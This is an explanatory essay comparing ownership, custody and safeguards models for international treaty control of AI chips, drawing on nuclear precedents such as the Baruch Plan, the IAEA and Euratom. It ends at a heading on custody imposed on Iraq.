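# Ownership, custody and safeguards: three models of international control over AI chips

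## What the three models are and how to tell them apart

Proposals for international control of AI chips would limit advanced AI by treaty. The parties would police the specialised processors that large AI systems need, because software is easy to copy and hard to police. The three models differ in how much control the parties would hand over to an international body. In the *ownership model*, an international body holds legal title to the chips and runs them or leases out their use. In the *custody model*, nations or firms keep title, but an international agency has physical possession of the chips or controls access to them. In the *safeguards model*, nations or firms keep both title and possession, and inspectors check declared facilities and what goes on in them.

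No treaty of this kind is in force for chips. Most of the relevant experience comes from nuclear energy, where the United States proposed the first model, ownership, in 1946, but most of the world eventually accepted the third, safeguards.

### What AI chips are and how to count them

An AI chip is a processor built to do a huge number of simple calculations at once, which is most of what training or running an AI model involves. Nvidia's H100, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are examples.

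Treaty drafters like AI chips as a target for controls partly because they are expensive and few firms can make them. The H100 came out in 2022 at $34,000, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research organisation Epoch AI. A leading AI project needs tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Several companies design them, but one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, fabricates nearly all of them. Three companies make most of the fast memory that goes inside, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the most complex machine used in the process. Huawei, which lost access to TSMC because of American export controls, uses a separate manufacturing chain and accounted for about 6 per cent of chips in 2025.

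Authorities can also count chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues for regulating hardware because chips are physical objects that an authority can find, measure and withhold, and because they come from a narrow supply chain. Training data, algorithms and finished models are intangible and easy to share.

In practice the counting has been poor. Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 ranges from the equivalent of 290,000 H100s to 1.6 million. A treaty can make chips countable, but nobody would have a full count when it began.

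A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one piece of arithmetic, such as a single multiplication. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP that go into it, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. The H100-equivalent is a unit of chip speed used to add up chips of different makes. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* would count a million TPUv7s as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

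Definitions vary a little. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute ("the MIRI agreement"), rates the H100 at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The second figure is higher because halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles the speed. The two measures give the same count for most chips but different counts for some, so a drafter has to specify one. Both figures come from a specification sheet, and Epoch AI warns that real performance can differ.

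The total compute used in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each, the fraction of that speed they reach in practice, and the time they run. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s working at half their 8-bit speed would take 7.3 days to complete a run of 10²² FLOP and two years to complete one of 10²⁴ FLOP, the size above which their treaty would ban training.

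### Four powers over one data centre

A hypothetical example is a privately owned data centre in one host state with 100,000 H100-equivalents. The chips alone would cost a little over $3 billion at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, about $500,000 for 16 H100s. If each chip needs a kilowatt, and the servers and building need as much again, the site might draw 200 megawatts. It could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours, by the same calculation as above.

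Yet The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that the world's stock had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026. The site would have held less than one per cent of that stock then, and it holds a smaller share now.

This data centre would be difficult to hide. Scher and colleagues think that data centres above this size can be detected from their physical footprint and power draw, and that intelligence services could probably find ones a tenth as large. So the argument is over who commands it. The host state is quite likely to be the United States. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 there, and about 10 per cent in China.

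"Who commands it" is several questions, and they already have different answers in ordinary commerce. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* finds that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, mostly rent their computing power from cloud companies. The renter can be in a different country from the machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that an AI supercomputer's location does not determine who uses it, because many are open to remote customers.

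A treaty can distribute four powers.

*Holding title* means being the legal owner, who can sell the chips, lease them out or scrap them.

*Having physical possession* means controlling the keys, the guards and the main power switch. Whoever has possession can unplug a chip or load it onto a lorry, even if someone else legally owns it.

*Deciding each use* means having the power to allow or refuse a particular job before it runs. This power matters more for chips than for a stockpile of bombs, because the same chip can train a forbidden model in the morning and answer customers' questions in the afternoon. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, most AI computing power goes to running existing models, so you can't tell what 100,000 chips are for from their presence alone.

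*Checking use* means finding out what the chips are doing or have done, without the power to refuse a use. An inspector who finds a forbidden run can report it, but someone else is responsible for stopping it.

| Power | Ownership model | Custody model | Safeguards model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding title | International body | Nation or firm | Nation or firm |
| Having physical possession | International body, or a tenant under its lease | International agency, or the owner if the agency controls access | Nation or firm |
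| Deciding each use | International body, directly or through lease terms | Agency allows or refuses; the owner chooses among permitted uses | Nation or firm, within the treaty's rules |
| Checking use | International body | International agency | International inspectors |

Under the ownership model, an international body acquires the data centre's 100,000 chips, perhaps without moving them, and the firm becomes at most the body's tenant. Under the custody model, the firm still owns the chips and can earn money from them, but agency staff control physical access to them, or the agency must approve each job before it starts. Under the safeguards model, the firm operates much as before, but inspectors visit to check the chips' serial numbers against a register and examine what the chips have been running.

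The bottom row of the table hardly varies. Under every model, an international body checks how the chips are used, so a promise of "rigorous international verification" doesn't help identify which model a treaty follows.

### Four questions to put to a clause

The table turns into a test. Put these questions to a clause in order, and stop at the first one that gives a model.

1. Who holds title to the chips? If an international body does, the clause belongs to the ownership model.
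2. Who has physical possession? If an international agency does, it is custody.
3. Who can refuse a particular use before it happens? If an international agency can, it is again custody, even where the chips sit in the owner's building behind the owner's guards.
4. Who checks use? If international inspectors do, and have none of the other powers, it is safeguards. If nobody from outside checks, the clause is only a promise.

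Most of the hard cases depend on the third question. Under a treaty rule that forbids all training above a certain size, the firm still decides which jobs to run within that limit, as a driver chooses a route within the speed limit. If the firm must get the agency's approval before each job, the agency decides, because it can refuse. A clause that requires approval only for large jobs creates custody for those jobs and safeguards for the rest. Hardware could make the two models harder to tell apart. If future chips carried a lock that ran only the jobs an agency had authorised, that agency would have custody even if it posted no guards.

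The test therefore applies first to individual clauses and only then to the treaty as a whole. A long agreement may well use all three models in different articles, in which case a single label for the whole would misdescribe some of them.

The test identifies which model a clause follows but reveals little about how strong the clause is. Suppose an international body bought the 100,000 chips, leased them all back to the firm, and stationed nobody at the site. This is the ownership model because the body has title. But the firm has the keys to the site and, depending on the lease, may control nearly all daily use. In a crisis, the host state's police could be in the building hours before anyone from the body. A drafter should therefore record the answers to all four questions, including those after the question that identified the model.

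### Labels that leave the question open

Much of the vocabulary comes from two nuclear institutions, one of which never existed.

The State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, proposed a United Nations agency called the Atomic Development Authority. The agency would have had exclusive control of all dangerous nuclear work, with power to own property and run mines and plants, while nations did the safe work under licence.

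The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the intergovernmental body that promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert safeguarded material to weapons. It monitors over 700 declared facilities worldwide, according to Scher and colleagues, but nations and firms own and run them.

Someone who calls for "international control" of AI chips today could mean any row of the table. In 1946 the phrase appeared in the title of a report that recommended something close to full agency ownership. President Truman still used it that way in an October 1948 speech (Truman Library, 1948), for a plan that gave an agency powers of ownership, operation and management. But when Bernard Baruch presented the American proposal to the United Nations in June 1946, he asked for "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities, as if either would do. He then asked that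 the Authority manage the plants making bomb material and own what they produced (*The Baruch Plan*, 1946). Managing a plant and owning its product are different arrangements on the four questions.

The word "centralise" is more misleading, because it sounds like a transfer of power. The book draft, an annotated treaty that appeared online with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would "centralize" every sizeable cluster of AI chips. According to its notes, this means bringing the clusters into monitored facilities, and governments need not take ownership. A large data centre may stay where it is and remain privately owned. The owner of a smaller cluster may have to move it into a bigger building and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. The MIRI agreement keeps this arrangement.

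A better word for all this is *consolidation*, which means moving chips into a limited number of declared facilities, whoever owns them. It concerns where the chips are and doesn't settle who holds any of the four powers. In the nuclear precedents, international ownership and custody were paired with dispersal. *The Baruch Plan* combined agency ownership of bomb material with a rule that stockpiles "should not be centralized", and the Statute of the IAEA obliges the Agency to distribute the special fissionable material in its possession so that no one country or region has a large concentration. Safeguards can also be paired with consolidation, as in the book draft. The reverse pairings are equally possible, since an agency with few guards would want its chips in few buildings. The data centre in the example is already highly consolidated, but a reader can't tell from that who holds its title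 or its keys.

The IAEA's Statute provides for all three models, although people who call for "an IAEA for AI" usually have in mind the inspections it is known for. Under the Statute, the Agency may apply safeguards to a state's nuclear activities at that state's request. It also has custody of nuclear material. It must store and protect materials "in its possession", and it may require states to deposit surplus fissionable material with it, under a clause in the text printed in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974). The Statute allows ownership too, since the Agency may acquire its own facilities, plant and equipment where what is otherwise available is inadequate. A drafter who copied the Statute and replaced "fissionable material" with "AI chips" would therefore include all three models in one treaty, probably without meaning to.

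### Two kinds of seizure, and withdrawal

"Seizure" has a similar problem, since it can describe opposite events.

*Host seizure* is a host state taking control of chips that an agency owns, holds or inspects. For example, soldiers might take over a data centre, expel the agency's staff and keep the chips. The nuclear drafters worried about this. *The Baruch Plan* lists the seizure of any plant "belonging to or licensed by the Authority" among the violations that deserve punishment. The Statute of the IAEA requires the Agency to guard the materials it holds against "forcible seizure".

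In *enforcement seizure*, by contrast, other states or an agency take chips from a state or firm as a remedy for breaking the rules. Recent drafts tend to consider blunter measures than removing the chips. The notes to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mention destroying the chips of a party that persists in violating the treaty, and Scher and colleagues mention disabling them.

A treaty that says only that "seizure of covered chips is prohibited" may also ban seizures made to enforce it, so the drafter has to specify who is taking chips from whom.

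Some takings fall outside both categories. Scher and colleagues suggest that the American government could bring chips together by using eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes if it pays compensation. If it did this before the agency owned, held or inspected anything, the taking would deprive the firm of its chips without weakening the treaty. It would be a domestic measure to carry out the treaty.

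In a *lawful withdrawal*, a state uses the treaty's exit clause, gives any notice the clause requires, and stops being bound when the notice period ends. Unlike a host state that seizes chips or a violator that provokes an enforcement seizure, the withdrawing state has broken no rule. Withdrawal changes the state's obligations but does not by itself move any chips.

Under the safeguards model, a state's lawful withdrawal from the treaty can cause little immediate disruption. When the notice period ends, the inspectors leave and the firm keeps the 100,000 chips it already had. Under the ownership model, the same withdrawal leaves an international body owning $3 billion of hardware in a country that no longer recognises the body's authority. If the host state then stops the body from removing its chips, it may be committing a host seizure or only exercising its rights. Unless the treaty says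 which, the two sides will argue about it while the host holds the chips.

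## Giving an international body ownership of the chips

In early 1946, a board of five consultants to the State Department wrote the best-known plan for putting a dangerous technology under international ownership. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, chaired the board, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was a member. The plan had competitors. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists seven proposals for controlling atomic energy made between July 1944 and June 1946. The board's plan is useful for a treaty on chips because the board went through a whole industry stage by stage and decided who should own and run each part.

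### What the Authority would have owned

Anyone making an atomic bomb has to find raw material, turn it into enough plutonium or uranium-235, and build the weapon. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* calls an activity "dangerous" if it solves any one of these problems, even if the other two remain unsolved. Uranium mining is dangerous under this definition because it supplies the raw material.

The Atomic Development Authority would carry out the dangerous activities itself. It would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, do all the mining, and own the refineries and stockpiles. It would build and run the plants that separate uranium-235 and the reactors that make plutonium, and take over Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that had made the material for the first American bombs. It would also study atomic explosives, which nations would be forbidden to do. The board wanted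 the Authority to know more about bombs than any government did, because otherwise it would not know at what point an activity became dangerous.

The "safe" activities stayed with nations and firms. Most of them depended on *denatured* fuel, which is mixed with another isotope of the same element. This spoils the material for bombs but leaves it usable in reactors, and ordinary chemistry cannot remove the added isotope. A country that wanted a research reactor would submit its design, receive a licence and lease the fuel. For power reactors, the Authority might require irremovable iron or lead parts to keep the operator from slipping in uranium to breed plutonium.

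| Activity | Who holds title | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Mining uranium and thorium | Authority, or the existing owner under a lease to the Authority | Authority |
| Refining, separating uranium-235, making plutonium | Authority | Authority |
| Generating power from denatured fuel | Nation or firm owns the reactor; Authority owns the fuel | Nation or firm, under licence, with frequent visits from the Authority |
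| Running small research reactors | Nation or firm owns the reactor; Authority owns the fuel | Nation or firm, under licence, with few visits |
| Using radioactive tracers in medicine and research | Nation or firm | Nation or firm, freely |

The plan that people remember as international ownership mixed the three models. The Authority had all four powers at the mines and separation plants, but at a power station it owned only the fuel. It could reject the reactor's design before construction started, which is a kind of custody. The national operator then ran the plant day to day and the Authority's engineers inspected it, which is close to safeguards.

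The board considered a total monopoly but rejected it because its members thought it would be hard to live under and would bring back, in a milder form, the irritation and suspicion they expected from inspection. Even so, the Authority's own plants would have produced roughly half of the world's atomic power, because making the fuel for each kilowatt from a safe reactor meant running a dangerous one at about one kilowatt.

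### The case against relying on inspection

According to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the board's members were at first preoccupied with making an inspection system work, and came to favour ownership as they studied the facts.

If every country may run nuclear plants but has promised not to make bombs, inspectors have to work out what each plant's owner intends, because a reactor that makes plutonium for bombs does much the same thing as one that makes it for power stations. They also have to watch every stage from the mine onwards, because no single check is reliable enough. The board quoted an estimate that one diffusion plant, which separates uranium, would need 300 inspectors if it were under national control. They would have to check on people, including senior people, as well as instruments, and keep track of where scientists worked.

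The board also doubted that capable people would take jobs as inspectors. An inspector can't look for a device whose working principle he has never heard of, so the agency needs people at the forefront of the field. Such people want to do research, and the board thought auditing other people's plants would bore them. It proposed that the Authority's own researchers and engineers do the inspecting in the course of their other work.

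The board's main argument, though, was political. If rival nations each run plants that they could use to make bombs, each will suspect the others, and the suspicion gives them a reason to start secret programmes. The board's members thought that no amount of technical skill would let inspectors cope with those suspicions.

Ownership changes what counts as an offence. If only the Authority may mine uranium, a mine run by anybody else is a breach, whatever the ore is for. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* called such a mine a "red light". An inspector has to find the mine but doesn't have to work out what its owner intends.

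This is the board's best argument, and it applies fairly well to chips, but it supports international ownership less than it seems to. An unauthorised mine is a red light because everyone except the Authority is banned from mining. The Authority owns mines because the world still wants uranium and somebody has to supply it. A treaty could forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a registered data centre. An unregistered cluster above that limit would then be just as much of a red light, even if private firms owned every registered chip in the world.

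Ownership adds protection against diversion inside the registered site. If the Authority runs the plant, no national operator is in the building with a reason to divert anything. But the body has to run the plant as well as hold the title, and it loses most of this advantage if it leases everything back to the previous owner.

Ownership does not remove the need to search for hidden plants either. The board wanted the Authority's geologists to have the right to survey any region, and suggested that the Authority might ask the International Court for access to other suspicious sites. James Conant and General Leslie Groves, who sat on the State Department committee that oversaw the board, still thought it had played down inspection too much.

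### From ownership to a trust

Bernard Baruch's delegation to the United Nations had less confidence in the board's plan than the board did. Fred Searls, a mining engineer on the team, doubted that anyone could manage all the world's uranium, and mining executives lobbied Baruch against the idea. John Hancock, another member of the team, pointed out that uranium is sometimes a by-product of mines that a country's economy depends on, and that such a country would never hand over those mines.

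In *The Baruch Plan*, the Authority has "dominion" over raw materials, and the form of control depends on the geology and economics of each deposit. "Dominion" could mean title, a licence or a duty to sell, so it would fail the first of the four questions. For the plants that make bomb material, the Authority had to own only the product. By the same test, this is custody of the plant combined with ownership of its output. A treaty on chips could copy this by having an international body manage a data centre that still belonged to a firm, although the "product" would be computing time, which can't be stored.

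The UN Atomic Energy Commission, a body of twelve states, then worked on the American proposal for two years. Its *Report to the Security Council* (1946) passed with ten votes in favour, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The report loosened the plan again, so that the agency would not have to own mines or unmined ore, and mandatory control would begin when the ore left the ground. The Soviet delegate took no part in discussing the draft, and the drafting committee could not agree on a passage saying that no state could escape punishment "by veto or otherwise".

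The second report, sent to the Security Council in September 1947 with a *Letter from the Chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission* (1947), explained what ownership would mean. The agency would hold title as a trust on behalf of all the signatory states jointly. A trustee legally owns something but must use it for others' benefit, on terms it did not set. The treaty would tightly limit the agency's right to dispose of anything. It would also fix the principles for distributing plants and stockpiles among countries, since the majority thought this affected world security too much for the agency to decide. The agency would have to agree on each plant's location with the host country.

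An international body that owns chips should probably have much narrower rights over them than an ordinary owner has. If a treaty gave the body title to 100,000 chips without limiting its rights, its governing board could in principle sell them to one of the body's members. A drafter who chooses ownership should list which of the owner's rights the body may use alone, which need a vote of the parties and which nobody has.

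The Commission reported an impasse in May 1948. The Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving its reports that summer. The General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan that autumn by 40 votes to 6, but the plan was never carried out. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

### Why the Soviet Union refused

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable". He complained that the control body would interfere in the internal life of states. He had a point, since an agency that owned mines and power stations would make economic decisions on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union could expect the agency's other members to outvote it. Baruch made this worse by insisting that no veto should protect violators.

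The Soviet and American plans also differed on when the United States would give up its bombs. In a telegram, the American ambassador in Moscow summarised Gromyko's counter-proposal as an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, all of which were American (Smith, 1946). Under the American plan, the international system would take effect in stages, and the United States would keep its bombs until adequate control was working.

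There is only weak evidence that the Baruch Plan failed because of ownership and that a milder treaty would have passed. Gromyko said that inspection was also incompatible with sovereignty, and the Soviet Union later offered only periodic visits to declared plants. *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, portrays Stalin and Molotov as following the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable. If they didn't want an agreement, proposing inspection instead of ownership would have made little difference.

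Still, ownership gave Gromyko an easy argument, and a modern negotiator could reuse it about data centres with few changes. The country with the most chips would have the most property to give up, and the others would ask what it kept in the meantime.

### Two bodies that did get title

International bodies have since become the owners of nuclear material in at least two cases, with very different results.

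Six West European states created the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) in a 1957 treaty. Under Article 86, the Community owns the *special fissile materials* (mostly plutonium and enriched uranium) that its members produce or import and that fall under its safeguards. Formally, this is the ownership that the board of 1946 wanted. But under Article 87, whoever properly came into possession of the material has an unlimited right to use and consume it, subject to the treaty's rules on safeguards, health and supply. Material that a member state has set aside for defence falls outside the safeguards, so the Community does not own it.

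An electricity company that buys enriched uranium in France therefore never owns it, but can load it into a reactor, burn it and bear the cost much as an owner would. On the four questions, the Community has title, the company has possession and decides each use, and the Community's inspectors do the checking. Except for ownership, this arrangement is the same as the safeguards model.

The Community does have stronger powers. Its Supply Agency has the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts and an option to buy material produced in the Community. If a company breaks the safeguards rules, the European Commission can put it under outside administration for up to four months or withdraw its material. A treaty could grant all of these powers without giving anyone ownership. Ownership also created extra work, because the parties had to transfer title when the United Kingdom left.

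The other case is the IAEA's bank of low-enriched uranium, which opened in 2019 at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Kazakhstan. The IAEA owns about 90 tonnes of it, roughly enough to fill one large power reactor. A country can buy from this reserve if its supply has broken down, it cannot get fuel on the market or from another state, and it has a good record under its safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The IAEA uses the payment to restock.

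Because the IAEA owns the uranium, only it can release the material, and no user has a right to it until the IAEA agrees. But the cylinders are stored in a Kazakh plant, protected by local guards and subject to the country's safety and security rules. The IAEA depends on an agreement with Kazakhstan to get its property out.

The bank was also unusually easy for an international body to own. Donors voluntarily contributed about $150 million to pay for it, the IAEA bought the uranium from willing sellers, and Kazakhstan offered to be host. The uranium sits unused in steel cylinders. A data centre of 100,000 chips would cost about twenty times as much as the bank and run day and night for customers whose businesses depend on it. Its present owner may also not want to sell.

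### Taking over the chips, step by step

An international body could own chips without using them to develop AI, although some recent proposals would have it do both. Ownership by itself involves five decisions.

**Which chips.** The 1946 board exempted quantities that were small compared with what a bomb needs. For chips, the natural comparison is the time a cluster would take to finish a forbidden training run. With the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the MIRI agreement, and chips working at half their 8-bit speed as before, the times are:

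| H100s left outside the body's ownership | Time to complete 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years |
| 100 | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 28 hours |

If the body took over only the giant data centres and left everyone else alone, smaller clusters could still break the treaty. The table shows that a cluster of 1,000 chips, which is tiny by the industry's standards, could do so in under a fortnight. So if the body owns only clusters of more than 10,000 chips, those with between 16 and 10,000 need custody or close inspection, and the treaty becomes a mixture like the one in 1946. A stricter limit on training would lower all of these thresholds.

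**Compensation.** The board of 1946 asked how nations and individuals should be compensated for their uranium reserves but left the question open, trusting that a practical answer would be found. The plants posed little difficulty because the American government already owned the dangerous ones, whereas most AI chips belong to companies.

In the United States, the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) that the clause protects movable goods, in that case raisins, as well as land. Compensation is normally the property's market value at the time of the taking, without the profits the owner would have gone on to make. A government that only restricts how people use their property often owes nothing. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), for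 example, the Court let the government ban the sale of eagle feathers that people already lawfully owned, without compensating them.

Under American law, the ownership model is therefore more expensive than a limit on the size of training runs. Taking title would require the government to pay for every chip, and taking physical possession while leaving title with the firm probably would too. A limit on training runs might well cost the Treasury nothing.

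Congress once did something similar with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which set up government control of the production, ownership and use of fissionable material. The act gave title to a federal commission and provided compensation for any private owners, though there was hardly any private material to buy at the time. Congress let private firms own fissionable material again in 1964.

Scher and colleagues' figure implies a price of $31,250 a chip. At that price, the 100,000 chips in the running example would cost about $3.1 billion, and the world stock, which the latest estimate puts at just over 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, would cost about $470 billion. The buildings, cooling and power supply would be extra.

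This figure is rough. The stock of chips has grown since January, which raises the total, but used chips sell for less than new ones, newer designs give more computing per dollar, and exempting small owners would lower the total. Some chips have hardly any market price because the firm that designed them has kept most of them for its own data centres. Owners and governments would also argue over the valuation date, because a treaty banning large training runs would make chips less valuable and every owner would ask for the price from the day before the ban.

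The treaty then has to specify who pays. If each state bought out its own firms and passed the chips on, the American bill would be close to $340 billion, about 72 per cent of the total. If the parties instead shared the cost by the scale for the UN's regular budget, where the United States pays 22 per cent, its share would fall to about $103 billion, and other countries' taxpayers would be sending large sums to American technology companies. Either version would probably be hard to get through a legislature.

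**Operation.** The board thought that running plants would keep the Authority competent and show its staff what was going on in the industry. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed limiting the Authority's role in electricity to running the reactor and handing over the power at the plant's output, with the host country deciding who got it. That works because whether a kilowatt-hour lights a school or a factory doesn't affect anyone's security. The use of computing time can affect security, so a body that ran the chips and handed over the hours without asking what they were for would give up the control it was set up to exercise.

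If the body does ask, it becomes something like the world's largest cloud company. It would schedule jobs, repair servers and answer customers' complaints. Its machines would also hold customers' secrets, including the weights of leading AI models, which are the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to copy a model. Staff from rival countries would run those machines, and a developer and its government might object to that more than to losing ownership of the chips.

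The body would probably own the chips and lease them back to the firms that already run them. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed leasing reactor fuel on terms that gave inspectors a right of access to the reactor. A chip lease could likewise list the permitted uses, forbid subletting without consent, let the body's staff in at any hour, and end immediately if the tenant broke the rules. The tenant would then be in breach of both the contract and the treaty, and the body could sue in the host state's courts, if those courts still recognized its ownership of the chips.

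The body would have to charge $6,250 a year to recover the price of a $31,250 chip over five years, or about 71 cents an hour if the chip runs constantly. That excludes electricity, buildings and staff. The rent could pay for the inspectors, but it would also give the body a financial reason to keep tenants it is supposed to evict.

Such a lease could leave the firm with everything except the title, as Euratom's electricity companies have. This would happen if the lease listed no forbidden uses and gave the owner no right to enter or to terminate.

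The body would have to keep replacing its chips. Unlike uranium-235, which can be stockpiled for a million years, chips wear out, and they become outdated well before that. Replacing a fifth of them each year would cost $625 million a year for the example data centre and about $94 billion a year for the whole January stock, at constant prices.

The body would have to decide every year how many new chips to order, and that decision would limit how much AI the world could run. Buying too few would raise the price of computing and make smuggled chips more attractive. Buying as many as customers wanted would build up the capacity that the treaty was meant to limit. The uranium Authority would also have had to decide how fast to expand, but its existing stocks, unlike chips, would not have lost most of their value while its members argued.

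It would be simpler for the body to take ownership of chips at the factory, before they reached any customer, which is this industry's closest equivalent to owning the mine. TSMC makes nearly all leading chips, so there are few factories to monitor. The body would still have to buy the chips already in use or wait for them to wear out, and until then their owners could use them to complete a forbidden training run.

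### How far chips are like uranium

The board's whole plan depended on atomic energy needing one scarce material. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* concedes that protection would have been vastly more difficult if atomic energy could have been produced from clay or iron. Chips are similarly scarce for the moment, because so few firms can make the best ones. But the scarcity lies in the factories and know-how, and a determined state can build factories, as China is trying to do. Uranium was also less scarce than the board supposed, and prospectors later found it in places where nobody in 1946 had expected it.

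The amount that matters is also less stable for chips than for plutonium. Physics fixes roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, though clever design can reduce it somewhat. The computing needed for an AI system of a given ability keeps falling as developers find better methods. The board expected the line between safe and dangerous to move with new discoveries, and wanted the Authority to redraw it. With chips, each time the Authority redrew the line, it would have to take and pay for more property that people had bought lawfully.

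Small holdings are a worse problem. Private citizens did not keep fissionable material in 1946, but universities, hospitals, banks and hobbyists all lawfully own AI chips. The board could exempt its small reactors because there was no practical way to make a weapon, even by combining the fuel from many of them. Chips can be combined, however, and a thousand owners with 16 H100s each have 16,000 between them, enough for 10²⁴ FLOP in about 18 hours if the machines were in one building. It would take longer over ordinary internet connections, perhaps much longer, but a treaty that exempted all these owners would depend on slow connections for its security.

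Chips have no equivalent of denatured fuel. The board could leave power reactors in national hands because a government that took the fuel would still need years to make a weapon from it. That may have been optimistic. In April 1946 twelve scientists from the bomb project, including Oppenheimer, issued a statement, printed with *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, to correct the public's idea of denaturing. They wrote that reversing it would probably take one to three years if a country first had to build a separation plant, but that significant bomb production might be only months away if the country had one hidden and ready. Baruch told the UN that the public had overestimated denaturing as a safety measure.

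With an H100 there is nothing to reverse, because the user only has to load different software. A manufacturer might one day build chips that physically cannot work together on a large training run, or that run only approved jobs. If the design were sound, the body could sell those chips freely and keep ownership of only the unrestricted kind, which would restore something like the 1946 division between safe and dangerous. Until then, the body has no safe version to lease out, and a tenant who controls access to the building can put the chips to dangerous use.

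## Placing nationally owned chips in an agency's custody

A firm whose chips are in an agency's custody keeps title to them, so it can still sell them or borrow against them, but it can't use them without the agency's consent.

An agency with custody of nationally owned chips possesses them without holding title, much as a warehouse does with a family's stored furniture. The family can collect its furniture at any time, but the agency can't give chip owners that right, because a government could collect its chips the day before it broke the treaty. A custody clause therefore has to settle who holds the keys, who guards the site, who can release the chips and on what conditions. In the nuclear cases, the conditions of release caused most of the trouble.

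### Eisenhower's bank

In *Atoms for Peace*, a speech to the UN General Assembly, Eisenhower (1953) proposed that the nuclear powers hand over some of their uranium and fissionable material to a new international agency. The agency would store and protect the material, and allocate it to power stations, farming and medicine. He thought scientists could make the store "essentially immune to surprise seizure". He did not say whether the contributors would still own the material.

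He thought the plan's great virtue was that it could start without a system of worldwide inspection, which governments had just spent years arguing over without result. The first contributions would be small, which made the plan easier to accept but also less useful, because a government that deposits a little and keeps producing gives up almost nothing. By his own account, the American stockpile was growing daily.

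The IAEA's Statute made contributions to the bank voluntary. Members decide how much material to contribute, and may store it themselves or, if the Agency agrees, in the Agency's depots, where guards count as Agency staff. But the Agency's board decides how to use the material, and a contributor can't insist on separate storage or choose which project receives its contribution. Few owners would deposit anything valuable on those terms, and governments mostly supplied each other directly.

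### The power to require deposits

The Statute also contains a much tougher clause, Article XII.A.5, on plutonium, which forms in reactor fuel and can be used in bombs once a chemical process called reprocessing has separated it out. Where the Agency applies safeguards, it can require the owner to use separated plutonium only for peaceful purposes, in reactors that exist or are under construction. It can also require the owner to deposit with the Agency any separated plutonium beyond what those reactors need.

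The owner keeps title to the plutonium and can ask for it back, and the Agency must then return it "promptly" for use under the same rules. The protection the article gives therefore depends on which requests the Agency must accept. A government planning to make bombs could ask for its plutonium and say it was for a reactor. If the Agency must accept that request, custody gives other countries little more than some warning. If the Agency can refuse, it decides whether a country's power stations get their fuel.

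According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Other Fissile Material* (2018), no member state has sought to activate the power, so nobody has had to settle which it is.

Governments tried to agree on how it would work. A 1977 article in the IAEA's *Bulletin* suggested a system to regulate the release of plutonium for export and for domestic use. Regulating domestic use was the bold part, because a government would need an international body's permission to use its own plutonium in its own reactor.

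The IAEA's director general convened a group of experts in December 1978 to work out a scheme for international plutonium storage. De Montmollin (1983) recounts in *Proposed Alternatives for International Plutonium Storage* that they spent three years on a single design. Then, in early 1982, a group of developing countries proposed a less restrictive version, and three other countries responded with one stricter than the original. The experts sent all three to the Agency's board without recommending any of them. Turrentine (1983), of the American arms control agency, wrote in *International Plutonium Storage* that some participants had broken ranks. The director general asked the board to let the work continue, but the board did not approve.

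A later expert report published by the IAEA (2005) attributes this failure, and several similar ones from the period, mainly to disagreement over what a country would have to promise before it could take part. Countries that planned to run reactors on plutonium also worried that suppliers would cut them off. Then the growth of nuclear power slowed, which eased fears that plutonium would become widespread. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies adds that the states with civil plutonium saw no need to involve anyone else.

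In a March 1982 parliamentary answer headed *Plutonium Storage*, a British minister supported the talks but did not expect Britain to store plutonium from reprocessing done in other countries.

Only a set of voluntary guidelines from 1998 survives. Nine states publish their plutonium holdings each year under these guidelines, but nobody checks that they follow the principles in them. By the end of 2016, the world had about 330 tonnes of separated plutonium outside weapons programmes. At the IAEA's planning figure of 8 kilograms per bomb, that is enough for roughly 40,000 bombs.

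This is a discouraging precedent for a chip treaty. The owners wouldn't agree to let an agency hold the material, even though the deposit power was already in force, the material was plainly dangerous, and they had more of it than they could use. Chip owners would probably be more reluctant, because they are short of chips.

### Custody imposed on Iraq

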